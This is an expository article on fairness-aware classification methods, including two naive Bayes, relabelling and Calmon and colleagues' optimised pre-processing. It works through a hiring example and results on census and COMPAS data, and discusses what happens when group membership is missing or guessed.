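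The finished model gives a new applicant a 0.54 probability of deserving the job with a degree and 0.30 without one, regardless of sex. It would therefore select all 42 degree holders, and the gap would be 0.36, the same as after relabelling. Because men in this example are more likely to have degrees, the decisions violate demographic parity even though the hidden labels are assumed to satisfy it.

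### Do the methods change the data?

None of the three methods changes a training record. Modified naive Bayes and two naive Bayes change four numbers in the model, which Kamishima and colleagues call virtual counts. Adding 0.2 to the count of hired women and subtracting it from the count of rejected women resembles relabelling a fifth of a person, and by the end of the worked example the loop had in effect relabelled 6.8 women and 13.44 men. But these numbers don't correspond to particular people, so nobody could use them to identify which records were supposedly wrong.

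Unlike relabelling, the loop also leaves the relation between degrees and hiring unchanged. Relabelling calculates the number of swaps from the recorded labels and stops once they are made, whereas the loop reclassifies everyone after each small change and continues until the predictions meet its target. An employer could publish the relabelled files for use with any classifier, but the loop's adjusted counts only make sense inside this model.

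The latent-variable model comes closer to correcting data because it estimates a fair label for each record. One could train another classifier on those estimates, but Calders and Verwer's method uses them only to fit its own model and keeps the recorded labels as part of the evidence throughout.

Later authors disagree about which stage the methods belong to. Kamiran and colleagues place the latent-variable model at the learning stage and adjusting cut-offs at the output stage. Kamishima and colleagues class two naive Bayes as post-processing, because it first fits a standard model and then modifies it. Boulitsakis-Logothetis (2022), in *Fairness-aware Naive Bayes Classifier for Data with Multiple Sensitive Features*, describes two naive Bayes as enforcing fairness during training, but calls the loop a post-processing routine. The disagreement is about whether training ends before or after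 the loop. None of these authors classes the methods as pre-processing.

### Results on the 2010 census data

Calders and Verwer tested their methods on artificial data and on the Adult census data, with sex as the protected attribute. Kamishima and colleagues reused the census data in 2012 and reported a gap between men and women of 0.19 in the recorded labels. Ordinary naive Bayes raised the gap to 0.34, and removing sex from the attributes only brought it down to 0.28.

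The increase to 0.34 is larger than the increase to 0.23 in Verwer and Calders's later chapter. Both figures come from the Adult dataset, so how much naive Bayes exaggerates a bias evidently depends on more than the dataset. The treatment of numerical attributes may explain part of the difference. The 2010 experiment divided attributes such as age into categories, whereas many standard programs fit a bell curve to them.

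Of the three corrections, two naive Bayes performed best on the census data, even though only the latent-variable model describes how the discrimination came about. The hiring example suggests why. Expectation maximisation looks for the figures that make the records most probable, and those figures can describe the records well without making the decisions equal. The latent-variable model also assumes a particular form of bias. If the employer's bias worked differently, or if the attributes are closely related to one another, the hidden label may capture some other pattern in the data. Two naive Bayes checks the gap directly, so it does not require a theory of the bias.

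### Balancing decisions instead of probabilities

Kamishima and colleagues set out to explain why the two naive Bayes method did better than methods with more elaborate fairness constraints. They distinguish model-based independence, where the label is independent of the protected attribute according to the model's own probabilities, from actual independence, where the classifier's decisions about real people are independent of that attribute. The two can differ because of model bias and the cut-off. The cut-off also brought the gap back after relabelling.

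An invented example from Kamishima and colleagues shows how much the cut-off alone can affect decisions. Two groups have the same rate of favourable labels, say 40%, and the classifier uses one yes-or-no attribute. In group A, 50% of people with the favourable label have the attribute, as do 20% of the others. In group B, the figures are 40% and 30%. Someone with the attribute in group A scores 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 for the favourable label and 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 against it, and so gets the favourable outcome. Someone with the attribute in group B scores 0.16 for and 0.18 against, and does not. The classifier accepts 32% of group A and nobody from group B, although the model's probabilities are exactly right for both groups. When Kamishima and colleagues varied the shared favourable rate from 0 to 1, they found only three values at which the decisions were independent of the group.

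The count-adjustment loop avoids this problem because it measures the gap in actual decisions about the training records. To test whether this explains its success, the researchers built two variants of the method that differ mainly in how they set the groups' starting rates. One fits separate models to men and women but gives both the same starting rate, which guarantees model-based independence. The other searches for the starting rates that make the groups' actual decisions match. The researchers used the Dutch census data and a 15,696-record version of Adult, and trained and tested on five different splits.

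| Method | Adult: accuracy | Adult: gap | Dutch census: accuracy | Dutch census: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes without sex | 82.0% | 0.348 | 78.7% | 0.159 |
| Same starting rate for both sexes | 82.0% | 0.160 | 80.8% | 0.346 |
| Two naive Bayes | 82.5% | 0.000 | 75.7% | −0.003 |
| Search for matching decisions | 83.7% | 0.002 | 76.5% | −0.002 |

Giving both sexes the same starting rate left a large gap in the Adult data. In the Dutch data, it left a gap more than twice as large as leaving out sex did. The two methods that balanced decisions came within 0.003 of parity on both datasets. This is strong evidence for the explanation, since all the corrected models in the table are built from the same separate naive Bayes models.

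Two naive Bayes was slightly more accurate than uncorrected naive Bayes on Adult, but this does not mean that discrimination can be removed without losing accuracy. The uncorrected model predicted a high income for 32.3% of people, when 23.5% had one. The loop's check on the total brought this down to 23.4% and removed many false positives. On the Dutch data, where the uncorrected model's total was already about right, the correction lowered accuracy by three percentage points.

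The search method's advantage over two naive Bayes also comes from its freedom to choose how many people to accept. On Adult, it predicted a high income for only 16.2% of people. When Kamishima and colleagues fixed this share at the rate in the training data, the search method's accuracy was 82.5% on Adult and 75.8% on the Dutch data, almost the same as for two naive Bayes. The simple loop with its 1% steps therefore did almost as well as a systematic search.

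They also tested how well the methods predict fair labels. Real datasets do not contain such labels, so they generated 100 pairs of artificial datasets, each with 10,000 records and 20 yes-or-no features. Eighteen features determined the fair label and the other two determined the group. The unfair label depended on all 20. The classifiers learned only from the unfair labels. Ordinary naive Bayes matched 96.5% of the unfair labels in the test data but 89.1% of the fair ones. Two naive Bayes matched 90.8% of the unfair labels and 93.2% of the fair ones, and its average gap was 0.014, compared with 0.183 for ordinary naive Bayes. The artificial data suit the method because the fair labels were generated independently of the group. The method would not bring this gain where the groups really differ in what the label measures.

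Kamishima and colleagues also balanced decisions using logistic regression, which adds up weighted attributes to produce a probability. They fitted a separate model to each sex and shifted each model's scores until the decisions matched. This version beat two naive Bayes on both datasets, with accuracy of 84.0% on Adult and 77.8% on the Dutch data and gaps of 0.001 or less. They doubt that pre-processing can achieve actual independence unless one knows which classifier will use the data. Someone who corrects a dataset for unknown recipients cannot observe the decisions that the balancing loop depends on.

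### More than two groups

The original loop compares one favoured group with one disadvantaged group. Boulitsakis-Logothetis's N-naive-Bayes extends it to any number of groups, including combinations such as black women or white men. The method fits one model per group, and the user marks some groups as privileged. On each pass, the program finds the privileged group with the highest rate of positive predictions and the non-privileged group with the lowest. It raises the lower rate if the total number of positive predictions is too low, and otherwise reduces the higher one.

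Only privileged groups can lose favourable predictions. The original loop based the step for women on the number of rejected men, but here each group's step is a share of its own count. In the hiring example, the first pass would add 0.4 to the count of hired women (1% of the 40 rejected women) instead of 0.2. Boulitsakis-Logothetis found that this greatly improved performance, especially when the groups differed widely in size.

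A second version of the loop aims at differential fairness, which a classifier meets at level ε if, for each possible outcome, no group's rate is more than e^ε times another's. This version does not check the total number of positive predictions. It raises the lowest rate among the disadvantaged groups or lowers the highest rate among the privileged ones, depending on which ratio is further from 1.

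The experiments used 2018 census data from California. One task was to predict incomes above $50,000, with race as the protected attribute. The other was to predict employment, with race and sex combined. The table gives averages over ten random splits. The gap is the highest rate of any privileged group minus the lowest rate of any other group.

| Method | Income: accuracy | Income: gap | Employment: accuracy | Employment: gap |
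|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded labels | – | 0.295 | – | 0.178 |
| Ordinary naive Bayes | 75.0% | 0.422 | 72.7% | 0.300 |
| Two naive Bayes | 75.8% | 0.361 | 72.0% | 0.295 |
| N-naive-Bayes, parity | 74.8% | 0.198 | 72.4% | 0.248 |
| N-naive-Bayes, differential fairness | 73.8% | 0.153 | 72.5% | 0.127 |

Two naive Bayes left a wider gap between the extreme groups than the recorded labels had, even though its average parity ratio on the income task was 0.89, well above the four-fifths threshold. An average over groups can hide one that does much worse than the rest. The extended method did better, but its gaps were still much larger than the near-zero gaps that Kamishima and colleagues obtained with two groups.

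It also overcorrected in places. On the employment task, the parity version gave the other groups favourable predictions at 1.3 times the privileged groups' rate on average, but a gap of 0.248 remained between the groups with the highest and lowest rates. Some disadvantaged groups had overtaken the privileged ones, while others were still far behind. The loop can take favourable predictions only from privileged groups, so it cannot correct a disadvantaged group that has risen too far. The differential-fairness version spread the predictions more evenly, with an average ratio of 1.06. On the income task, it reduced ε from 1.41 under ordinary naive Bayes to 0.31, which lowered the largest permitted ratio between two groups' rates from about 4.1 to about 1.4.

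## How does optimised pre-processing decide what to change?

Relabelling follows a fixed rule for choosing which labels to change. In *Optimized Pre-Processing for Discrimination Prevention*, Calmon, Wei and colleagues (2017) instead specify the properties the data should have and use a program to search for changes that produce them. The user sets how similar the groups' outcomes must be and how much any one person's record may change. The program then meets both limits while keeping the data as a whole as close as possible to the original. It can change attributes as well as labels and handle several protected attributes at once.

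The paper appeared at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS. NIPS (2017) published the comments of four anonymous reviewers. A preprint from April 2017 describes in more detail what the method does to the data.

### A random rule for every kind of person

The method treats people as the same kind if they have the same group, attribute values and label. The employer's files contain eight kinds, such as rejected women with a degree. For each kind, the program chooses a probability for every combination of attributes and label that the changed record could have. A rejected woman with a degree might keep her record with probability 0.8 and become a hired woman with a degree with probability 0.2. In symbols, the rule is

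P(x′, y′ | x, y, s),

where s is the person's group, x and y are the attributes and label on file, and x′ and y′ are their replacements. The program then makes a separate random draw for each person. It never changes anyone's group.

Every attribute must have a limited number of values, so the user has to divide numbers such as age into bands. The preprint's main example uses the COMPAS data, with four groups, 18 combinations of attribute values and two labels, which gives a support size of 4 × 18 × 2 = 144. Each of these 144 kinds of record can turn into any of 36 combinations of attributes and label, so the rule consists of 5,184 probabilities.

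### The limit on differences between groups

Calmon and colleagues compare two groups' rates, p and q, through their ratio. The user chooses a tolerance ε, and the changed data must satisfy

|p/q − 1| ≤ ε

for every pair of groups, in both orders and for both labels. In the employer's files, the hiring rates of 0.6 and 0.2 give a value of 2, and the rejection rates of 0.8 and 0.4 give a value of 1. Because the limit applies in both orders, it means that no group's rate may be more than 1 + ε times another's.

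Calmon and colleagues chose a ratio because of the four-fifths rule, which corresponds to ε = 0.25 (1/0.8 = 1.25). Their limit is stricter than the rule because it also covers the unfavourable outcome. An employer who hired 99% of men and 95% of women would easily satisfy the four-fifths rule but reject women five times as often as men. Calmon and colleagues warn that the ratio may be unnecessarily restrictive when rates are low. For example, acceptance rates of 2% and 1% violate the limit for any ε below 1.

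The user can also compare each group with a target rate instead of with the other groups. Ten groups then need ten comparisons instead of 45, but someone has to choose the target. In the preprint's example with the Adult data, Calmon and colleagues use the overall rate in the original data, and they admit that this could perpetuate bias. For instance, if the employer was unfair only to women, the right hiring rate for women might be 0.6, not the overall 0.4.

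When there are several protected attributes, the limit covers every combination, such as black women or white men. "Optimized Pre-Processing for Discrimination Prevention" notes that this is stricter than most legal rules, which tend to take one attribute at a time.

The preprint also proves a connection between unequal rates and how well someone can guess people's groups from the decisions. Suppose someone sees only the employer's decisions and has to guess each applicant's sex. The best strategy is to guess "man" for everyone hired and "woman" for everyone rejected. This is right for 70 of the 100 applicants, 1.4 times the 50 that always guessing "man" would get right. So whatever target one chooses, at least one group's hiring or rejection rate must differ from it by 40% or more. If a correction brings every group's rates close to the target, the decisions are almost no help in guessing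 who belongs to which group.

### The distortion limit

The user gives every possible change to a record a cost, with zero for no change. For each kind of person, the expected cost under the random rule must not exceed a distortion limit, c:

Σ P(x′, y′ | x, y, s) × cost of changing (x, y) to (x′, y′) ≤ c,

where the sum runs over all possible replacements. If moving someone to the next age band costs 1 and c is 0.25, the rule can do this to at most a quarter of the people of any one kind, and then it can make no other costly change to that kind.

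The limit, c, can vary between kinds of people. A limit of zero rules out any change that has a penalty, and an infinite penalty rules out a particular change whatever the limit. If the user gives every undesirable change a penalty of 1 and every other change a penalty of 0, c is the highest permitted probability of an undesirable change.

To give individuals some protection, Calmon and colleagues apply the limit to each kind of person separately. If they limited only the average change over the whole dataset, the program could drastically change the records of rare kinds of people without affecting the average much.

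Without a distortion limit, the program could solve the problem trivially by replacing each person's attributes and label with those of someone drawn at random from the whole dataset. On average, 40% of the men and 40% of the women in the employer's files would then have the label "hired", and the data as a whole would have the same distribution as before. But the new records would contain no information about the people they belonged to. A woman with a degree would have a 58% chance of being recorded without one, because 58 of the 100 applicants have no degree. This would be especially unfair to later applicants, whose records go through the same process before the classifier assesses them.

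### Utility loss

Many rules may satisfy both limits. The program chooses one that minimises the utility loss, the distance between the original distribution of attributes and labels, P(x, y), and the new one, P(x′, y′). In full, the problem is to

- minimise the distance between P(x′, y′) and P(x, y),
- while keeping |p/q − 1| ≤ ε for every pair of groups and both labels,
- and keeping the expected cost at or below c for every kind of person.

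The published experiments use total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions. It equals the smallest share of records that must change to turn one distribution into the other. The preprint's COMPAS example uses Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure from information theory that is also zero when the distributions are identical.

Keeping the distance between the distributions of the old and new data small is meant to make a model trained on the new data resemble one trained on the old data, such as a bank's existing policy for approving loans. One of the NIPS reviewers asked whether anyone could prove that a small distance keeps a classifier useful, and suggested that the answer would also depend on the type of classifier. Both distributions pool all the groups, so the distance can be zero even if many records have changed.

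### The hiring example with labels only

Suppose the program sees only each applicant's sex and label, and may change only the label. It can achieve exact parity by changing each rejected woman's label with probability 1/4 and each hired man's with probability 1/3:

- women's hiring rate: 0.2 + 1/4 × 0.8 = 0.4
- men's hiring rate: 0.6 − 1/3 × 0.6 = 0.4

The overall hiring rate is still 40%, so there is no utility loss. On average, ten women gain the label "hired" and ten men lose it, the same numbers as with relabelling. But relabelling chose the women with the highest scores and the men with the lowest, whereas this rule gives every rejected woman the same chance. The numbers also vary between runs. Usually between 7 and 13 women change label, so in a file this small the rule achieves parity only on average.

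Now suppose the user decides that nobody's label may change with a probability above 0.2. The women's rate can then rise only to 0.36 and the men's can fall only to 0.48. Since 0.48/0.36 = 1.33, no solution exists for any ε below 1/3. Other limits give these results:

| Highest permitted chance of a label change | Women's hiring rate | Men's hiring rate | Smallest possible ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 2.00 |
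| 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.13 |
| 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.00 |

Parity becomes possible at a limit of about 0.29, but achieving it at that limit raises the overall hiring rate to 43%. Parity without any utility loss requires a limit of at least 1/3.

The utility loss has more influence once the program also sees who has a degree. Of the 40 people hired, 24 have a degree and 16 do not. The simple rule above would change these numbers to about 19 and 21, weakening the link between degrees and hiring, with a utility loss of 0.09. To keep the original numbers, the program must change as many men's labels as women's among people with degrees, and do the same among people without. Several rules achieve this. The one that keeps the highest individual probability as low as possible is:

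| Applicants | Records | Chance of a label change | Expected changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected women with a degree | 8 | 0.56 | 4.4 |
| Rejected women without | 32 | 0.17 | 5.6 |
| Hired men with a degree | 20 | 0.22 | 4.4 |
| Hired men without | 10 | 0.56 | 5.6 |

Like relabelling, this rule is most likely to change the labels of rejected women with degrees and hired men without degrees. But relabelling changed those labels with certainty, which left 32 hired people with degrees and 8 without, and so made a degree look more important than it had been to the employer. The utility loss was 0.16.

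### Why a computer can find the best rule

In some optimisation problems, a program can get stuck at a solution that is better than all similar ones but much worse than the best. This cannot happen if the problem is convex, which roughly means that any mixture of two acceptable solutions is also acceptable and no worse than the average of the two.

If two random rules both satisfy the limits, tossing a coin for each person to choose between them gives a third rule that also satisfies them. The third rule's group rates and expected costs are halfway between those of the first two, so its expected cost also stays below c. The limit on ratios still holds because it can be written without a fraction, as p ≤ (1 + ε) × q, and if two pairs of rates satisfy this inequality, so do their averages. A programmer's proposal to add the method to Fairlearn, a fairness toolkit, contains a line of code in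 this form (rakesh9177, in *ENH Optimized Preprocessing Algorithm nips 2016*).

The remaining condition is that the utility loss of a mixture of two rules must not exceed the average of their losses. Total variation distance, Kullback–Leibler divergence and many other standard measures meet it. A program can therefore find the best available rule by improving one step by step until no improvement is possible. If the rule had to treat everyone of the same kind identically, with no random draws, it could not use these mixtures, and the program would have to search through separate combinations of changes. The published experiments used a standard solver and took minutes on a laptop.

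### New cases at decision time

With relabelling or reweighing, a new applicant's file goes into the classifier unchanged. Optimised pre-processing changes it first, because the classifier has learned from changed attributes. But the rule depends on the label, which a new applicant does not have yet. The program therefore averages over the possible labels, weighting each by how common it was among earlier people with the same group and attributes:

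P(x′ | x, s) = Σ P(y | x, s) × P(x′ | x, y, s),

where the sum runs over the possible labels y.

Suppose the rule adds a degree to the records of 10% of rejected women without one, but never to those of hired women. Of the 38 women without a degree in the employer's files, 32 were rejected. A new female applicant without a degree therefore has a 32/38 × 0.1, or about 8%, chance of having one added to her record. Because this is random, the classifier can receive different records for two women with identical qualifications. The program also needs the applicant's sex as an input, because the probabilities depend on it.

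If the user sets the same distortion limit for both labels, that limit also holds for new applicants. If the limits differ, the limit for new applicants is the average of the two, weighted in the same way as the rule.

Calmon and colleagues argue that the limit on group differences also applies to a model's predictions, provided that the model can use the protected attribute and reproduces the label probabilities in the changed data. This is true of average probabilities, but selecting people with a cut-off can still bring the gap back. In the hiring example with degrees, men in the changed data have a 0.52 probability of being hired with a degree and 0.22 without one, while women have 0.70 and 0.30. Both sexes average 0.4, but a cut-off at one half selects only the 42 degree holders, and the gap is 0.36 again.

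Software documentation gives users little warning of this. For *BiMi Sheets*, Defrance, Bied and colleagues (2025) checked the online documentation of several fairness toolkits. They could not find a statement of whether AI Fairness 360's version of optimised pre-processing guarantees fairness, which types of dataset it accepts, or which combinations of protected attributes it can handle.

### The COMPAS demonstration

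The preprint applied the method to about 5,000 white and African-American defendants in the COMPAS data, with race and sex as the protected attributes. The other attributes were age band, number of prior offences and whether the current charge was a felony or a misdemeanour. The authors set these costs:

| Change to a record | Cost |
|---|---|
| Age or prior offences, to the next band | 1 |
| Felony to misdemeanour, or the reverse | 2 |
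| "Reoffended" to "did not reoffend" | 2 |
| Age or prior offences, by more than one band | 10,000 |
| "Did not reoffend" to "reoffended" | 10,000 |

The costs of changes to attributes were squared before being added up. The cost of 10,000 is meant to prevent nearly all the changes it applies to. In particular, it prevents the program from equalising the groups by recording people who did not reoffend as reoffenders.

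With a distortion limit of 0.25, the program found no solution when ε was about 0.2 or lower. Above roughly 0.6, the original data already met the limit set by ε, so the program changed nothing. Between those values, the utility loss fell smoothly as ε rose.

The authors then set the distortion limit to 0.5 and ε to 0.1. This changed the share of each group recorded as reoffending as follows:

| Group | Before | After |
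|---|---|---|
| African-American men | 0.593 | 0.404 |
| White men | 0.430 | 0.404 |
| African-American women | 0.393 | 0.393 |
| White women | 0.367 | 0.367 |

The men's rates stopped falling at 0.404 because this is 1.1 times the white women's rate, the highest ratio that ε = 0.1 allows. The women's rates were already within that ratio of each other, so the program did not change them. The overall rate fell because the program could remove reoffending labels but hardly ever add them, whereas relabelling would have kept the overall rate constant.

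These results do not fit the penalties given in the preprint. The program has to change about 32% of African-American men's reoffending labels to bring their rate down from 0.593 to 0.404. At a penalty of 2 per change, a distortion limit of 0.5 allows only 25%, which would leave the rate at 0.445, or 1.21 times the white women's rate. The problem would then have no solution at ε = 0.1. A penalty of 1 fits much better. It permits the reported changes, and with the tighter distortion limit of 0.25 it implies that solutions disappear just above ε = 0.2, as reported. The program probably used a penalty of 1, and the preprint's description is probably wrong.

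The program changed attributes as well as labels. For young African-American men who had reoffended, it most often removed the reoffending label, and next most often moved them from the under-25 age band to the 25–45 band. It treated young white men who had reoffended in much the same way, but changed their records less often. Moving people between age bands raised the recorded reoffending rate among middle-aged white men with one to three prior offences, although the program almost never added a reoffending label to anyone's record.

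In a later note on their software, Calmon and colleagues report that in the Adult data the method mainly increased the number of high-income classifications for well-educated older women and for younger women with eight years of education. Such patterns help an organisation see where the groups' outcomes differ most, but they depend on the costs it has chosen. The preprint presents the COMPAS results only as evidence that the method is technically feasible, and takes no position on whether courts should use such data.

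### Who decides what a change costs?

Three of the four NIPS reviewers raised concerns about the settings. One pointed out that the user has to choose a tolerance for every constraint and a penalty for every change, and asked for guidelines or default values. Another said the paper did not properly explain the penalty of 10,000, though the figure seemed reasonable. A third thought it could be difficult to define new penalties for every dataset, and asked how sensitive the results were to them.

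Boswell and Prakash raise the same problem for courts. They are concerned that the optimised pre-processing paper gives no guidance on the distortion limit, since the choice could greatly affect the outcome of cases and a programmer could set it arbitrarily without legal oversight. A code reviewer discussing the Fairlearn proposal also called the distortion function crucial but "quite tricky", because users apparently have to define it for each dataset. The reviewer could not see an obvious way to make this user-friendly.

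In the published paper, Calmon and colleagues reply that they chose the costs by their own judgement, for demonstration and not to improve their results. They say practitioners can easily adjust the costs. For ε, they recommend consulting experts and the people affected, and considering legal standards such as the four-fifths rule. They offer no comparable procedure for choosing the costs.

Leaving the costs to the user is reasonable, because a bank and a court have different reasons to object to a change in someone's record. The reviewer who criticised the number of settings also saw this freedom as a strength. But the reply does not address how sensitive the results are to the costs, and the COMPAS figures suggest that they can be very sensitive. In the preprint's main example, raising a single cost from 1 to 2 leaves the problem without a solution. An organisation that uses the method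 should therefore publish its costs and show what happens under other plausible values.

### When the limits conflict

Two reviewers objected that the limit on group differences and the distortion limit conflict, so there may be no rule that satisfies both. The user would then have to relax one limit and try again, which one reviewer called "non-ideal". The published paper acknowledges in a sentence that this can happen and refers readers to an example in its supplement. The accompanying software checks whether a solution exists before going any further.

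The same reviewer asked whether a failure reveals something about the dataset. In the hiring example, it shows that the employer's gap is too large to close using only the changes that the user considers acceptable. A user who set the limit on label changes at 0.2 must decide whether to accept that a man's chance of being hired will be at least a third higher than a woman's, or to allow more changes.

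Reversing the problem can show the user's options more clearly. Khodadadian, Ghassami and Kiyavash (2021), in *Impact of Data Processing on Fairness in Supervised Learning*, fix the amount of distortion and search for the smallest difference between groups. Their problem is also convex, but they start with a finished classifier and change only the attributes that go into it. They measure distortion by how far the classifier's predictions depart from the true outcomes. Their main measure of discrimination is based on equal error rates, though they say the same properties hold for demographic parity.

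"Optimized Pre-Processing for Discrimination Prevention" proves that, when the program knows each person's group, there is a minimum level of distortion below which no solution exists, and a higher level at which discrimination can reach zero. Between the two, allowing more distortion always reduces discrimination, but each further increase helps less than the one before. The hiring example follows the same pattern. Raising the permitted chance of a label change from 0 to 0.1 lowers the smallest possible ε by 1.07, while raising it from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers it by only 0.60. An organisation can use a table or graph of these values to compare the smallest possible ε under each limit before it chooses one.

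### Rare but drastic changes

The distortion limit usually restricts an average, so it allows a few people's records to change a great deal if most others stay the same. One NIPS reviewer gave the example of an excellent loan applicant whose record has a small probability of changing drastically for the worse. If such a change counts as a distortion of 10 and the limit is 0.5, it could happen to one in 20 applicants like this one.

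Calmon and colleagues' formulation lets the user control drastic changes in two ways. The user can rule out a change by giving it an infinite penalty, or can limit its probability directly. Their COMPAS experiments come close to the first option by using a penalty of 10,000. With a distortion limit of 0.5, this allows a false reoffending label for at most one in 20,000 people of any given kind.

For the Adult data, they used the second option and set three limits on probability:

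| Change to a record | Highest permitted probability |
|---|---|
| Lower income, same age, at most one more year of education | 0.10 |
| Age changed by a decade, at most one more year of education | 0.05 |
| Age changed by more than a decade, less education, or more than one extra year of it | 0 |

These settings meet the reviewer's objection for age and education. However, a user has to think of every drastic change in advance, because the program cannot otherwise identify which changes matter. The limit also compares each person's new record only with their old one and does not directly compare people with one another, so two applicants with identical files can still end up with different records. Another reviewer saw no evidence that the method ensured individual fairness, but the authors say it does so to a degree.

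Smaller changes can matter just as much if they are frequent. Boswell and Prakash imagine a defendant whose case depends on the number of previous convictions. After optimised pre-processing, the system compares him with cases in which that number may be partly invented, so invented facts help to decide the outcome. The published COMPAS settings allow many such changes. Moving someone to the next band of prior offences counts as a distortion of 1, and the distortion limit is 0.4 for African-American defendants and 0.3 for white ones. The rule could therefore change the recorded number of prior offences for up to 40% of African-American defendants of a given kind. Moving up a band counts the same as moving down, so the classifier could receive a record of one to three prior offences for a defendant who has none, unless the user has ruled that change out.

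## Do the methods need to know each person's group?

Optimised pre-processing changes each new applicant's record in a way that depends on the applicant's group. Relabelling needs the group only once, to correct the training data, so a bank that used it could later decide on loans without asking applicants their sex. The methods compare as follows:

| Method | Use of group in training | Use of group for each new person |
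|---|---|---|
| Relabelling | To choose which labels to change | None |
| Reweighing | To set each record's weight | None |
| Two naive Bayes | To fit a model to each group and adjust its counts | To choose the model |
| Optimised pre-processing | To find the random rule and change each record | To change the record, and usually as an input to the classifier |

Even with relabelling or reweighing, an organisation has to know the groups of some later applicants to measure the gap in its decisions.

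### Should a classifier see the group?

Kamiran and Calders designed their methods so that the final classifier would not need the protected attribute. They argue that it is contradictory to use sex in a decision that should not depend on sex. A classifier that has access to the attribute may also introduce "reverse discrimination" to cancel out the original bias, and the organisation using it could be legally accountable for that.

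Experiments on the Adult dataset gave very similar results whether or not sex was available at prediction. A likely reason is that sex and income are unrelated overall in the corrected training data, so a classifier gains little from using sex as an input.

There are also reasons to use the attribute. Kamiran and Calders acknowledge that a classifier without it has strictly less information, and that the best possible trade-offs between accuracy and the gap rely heavily on it. *Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning* (2017) gives an extreme example, in which another attribute indicates success in the majority but failure in the minority. The most accurate simple classifier that does not use the group classifies everyone in the majority correctly and everyone in the minority incorrectly. Two naive Bayes can handle this because it fits a separate model to each group.

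### Why the 2017 guarantee can fail

Calmon and colleagues guarantee similar predicted rates only if the classifier can use the protected attribute. Without it, the classifier can learn only how common each label is among all people with the same attributes. For group s, its predicted rate is approximately

Σ P(y′ | x′) × P(x′ | s),

where x′ and y′ are the changed attributes and label, and the sum runs over all combinations of attributes. The group's rate in the changed data is

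Σ P(y′ | x′, s) × P(x′ | s).

The program limits differences in the second quantity, but the first can still differ between groups.

In the hiring example, one label-changing rule gave men and women the same hiring rate, 0.4, without any utility loss. It produced these figures:

| | Men | Women | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share with a degree | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| Hiring rate with a degree | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
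| Hiring rate without | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.28 |

A classifier that isn't given sex as an input learns only the rates in the last column. Its average predicted rate is 0.6 × 0.57 + 0.4 × 0.28 = 0.45 for men and 0.24 × 0.57 + 0.76 × 0.28 = 0.35 for women. The predictions therefore have a gap of about 0.11 between men and women, even though the changed labels have none.

The figures of 0.57 and 0.28 are the same as in the employer's original files, so the correction changed nothing for this classifier. Such a classifier learns only from the pooled data, which a low utility loss keeps close to the original. To close the gap, the program has to change people's attributes as well as their labels.

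The guarantee survives if the new label depends on group only through the new attributes:

P(y′ | x′, s) = P(y′ | x′).

In the changed data, men and women with degrees would then have the same hiring rate, as would men and women without degrees. The two sums above would be equal, so limiting one would limit the other.

### Why the hidden version is harder to solve

To meet this condition, Calmon and colleagues require the random rule to have the form

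P(x′, y′ | x, y, s) = P(y′ | x′) × P(x′ | x, y, s).

The program first draws a person's new attributes, then draws a new label using only those attributes. It has to find the probabilities for both draws. Because these probabilities are multiplied together, a mixture of two acceptable rules may not be acceptable, which makes the problem non-convex.

For example, suppose rule A gives degrees to 60% of men and 20% of women, and labels exactly the people with degrees "hired". Rule B gives degrees to 20% of men and 60% of women, and labels exactly the people without degrees "hired". Under either rule alone, the label depends only on the new degree. But if we toss a coin to choose which rule applies to each person, 75% of the men with degrees are hired and only 25% of the women with degrees. The label now also depends on sex, so the mixture breaks the condition.

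The preprint offers two workarounds. The first keeps the original relation between attributes and labels, P(y | x), and searches only for changes to the attributes. In the hiring example, the program could remove the degree from 30% of the men with one and add a degree to 24% of the women without one. On average, 21 people of each sex would then have a degree, and the utility loss would be zero.

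With this approach, the employer can train the classifier on the original files, because the relation between degrees and hiring has not changed. The new attributes are also unrelated to sex in this example, so any classifier that uses only those attributes reaches parity on average, even after applying a cut-off. A classifier that selects everyone with a recorded degree would select 42% of each sex.

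However, Calmon and colleagues warn that the first workaround may leave no rule that satisfies the other limits. In the example, the program redraws every label, and even people with a degree get the label "hired" only 57% of the time. Anyone the employer hired therefore has at least a 43% chance of losing that label. A user who capped the chance of a label change at 20% would get no solution.

The second workaround optimises the two factors in turn. It fixes P(y′ | x′) and finds the best changes to the attributes, then fixes those changes and finds the best P(y′ | x′), and repeats. Each step is a convex problem and never increases the utility loss, but the process can get stuck far from the best solution.

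Neither workaround removes the need to know a new applicant's group. The classifier works without it, but the program still uses it to decide how to change the applicant's record. A man could lose a job because the program deleted his degree, which it would not have done if he were a woman. The classifiers in Calmon and colleagues' main published experiments did use the protected attribute, so those results do not show how well the method works when the attribute is hidden from the classifier.

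### When the recorded group is wrong

All these methods need each person's group for training, but many organisations have incomplete records of it or none. *Evaluating Fairness of Machine Learning Models Under Uncertain and Incomplete Information* (2021) gives the example of a small lender that deliberately keeps no demographic records. American mortgage lenders must report applicants' race, but applicants may decline to state it.

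Errors in the recorded group weaken relabelling in two ways. Suppose the employer's files list five of the men as women and five of the women as men, so 10% of the records are wrong, and that these people were hired at the usual rates for their true sex. The recorded gap is then 0.32 instead of 0.40, so the swap formula gives eight swaps instead of ten. Some of those swaps also go to the wrong people. If the program picks at random among the eligible records, the true gap after relabelling is still about 0.11, more than a quarter of the original gap.

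### When the group is a guess

Organisations that lack group data often guess it. A common American method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, uses a person's surname and address to estimate the probability that they belong to each racial group. According to *STRATA* (2025), wrong guesses tend to shrink measured differences between groups, and in small-business lending they have understated gaps in approval rates by as much as 43%.

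Guessing groups can also lead to overestimates of disparity. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2018) examines why this had sometimes happened and proposes using each person's group probabilities directly instead of assigning everyone to a single group. *Evaluating Fairness of Machine Learning Models Under Uncertain and Incomplete Information* found that models that guessed groups more accurately were not always more useful for estimating bias. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) cites earlier work showing that guessed race alone can only place common measures of disparity within a range.

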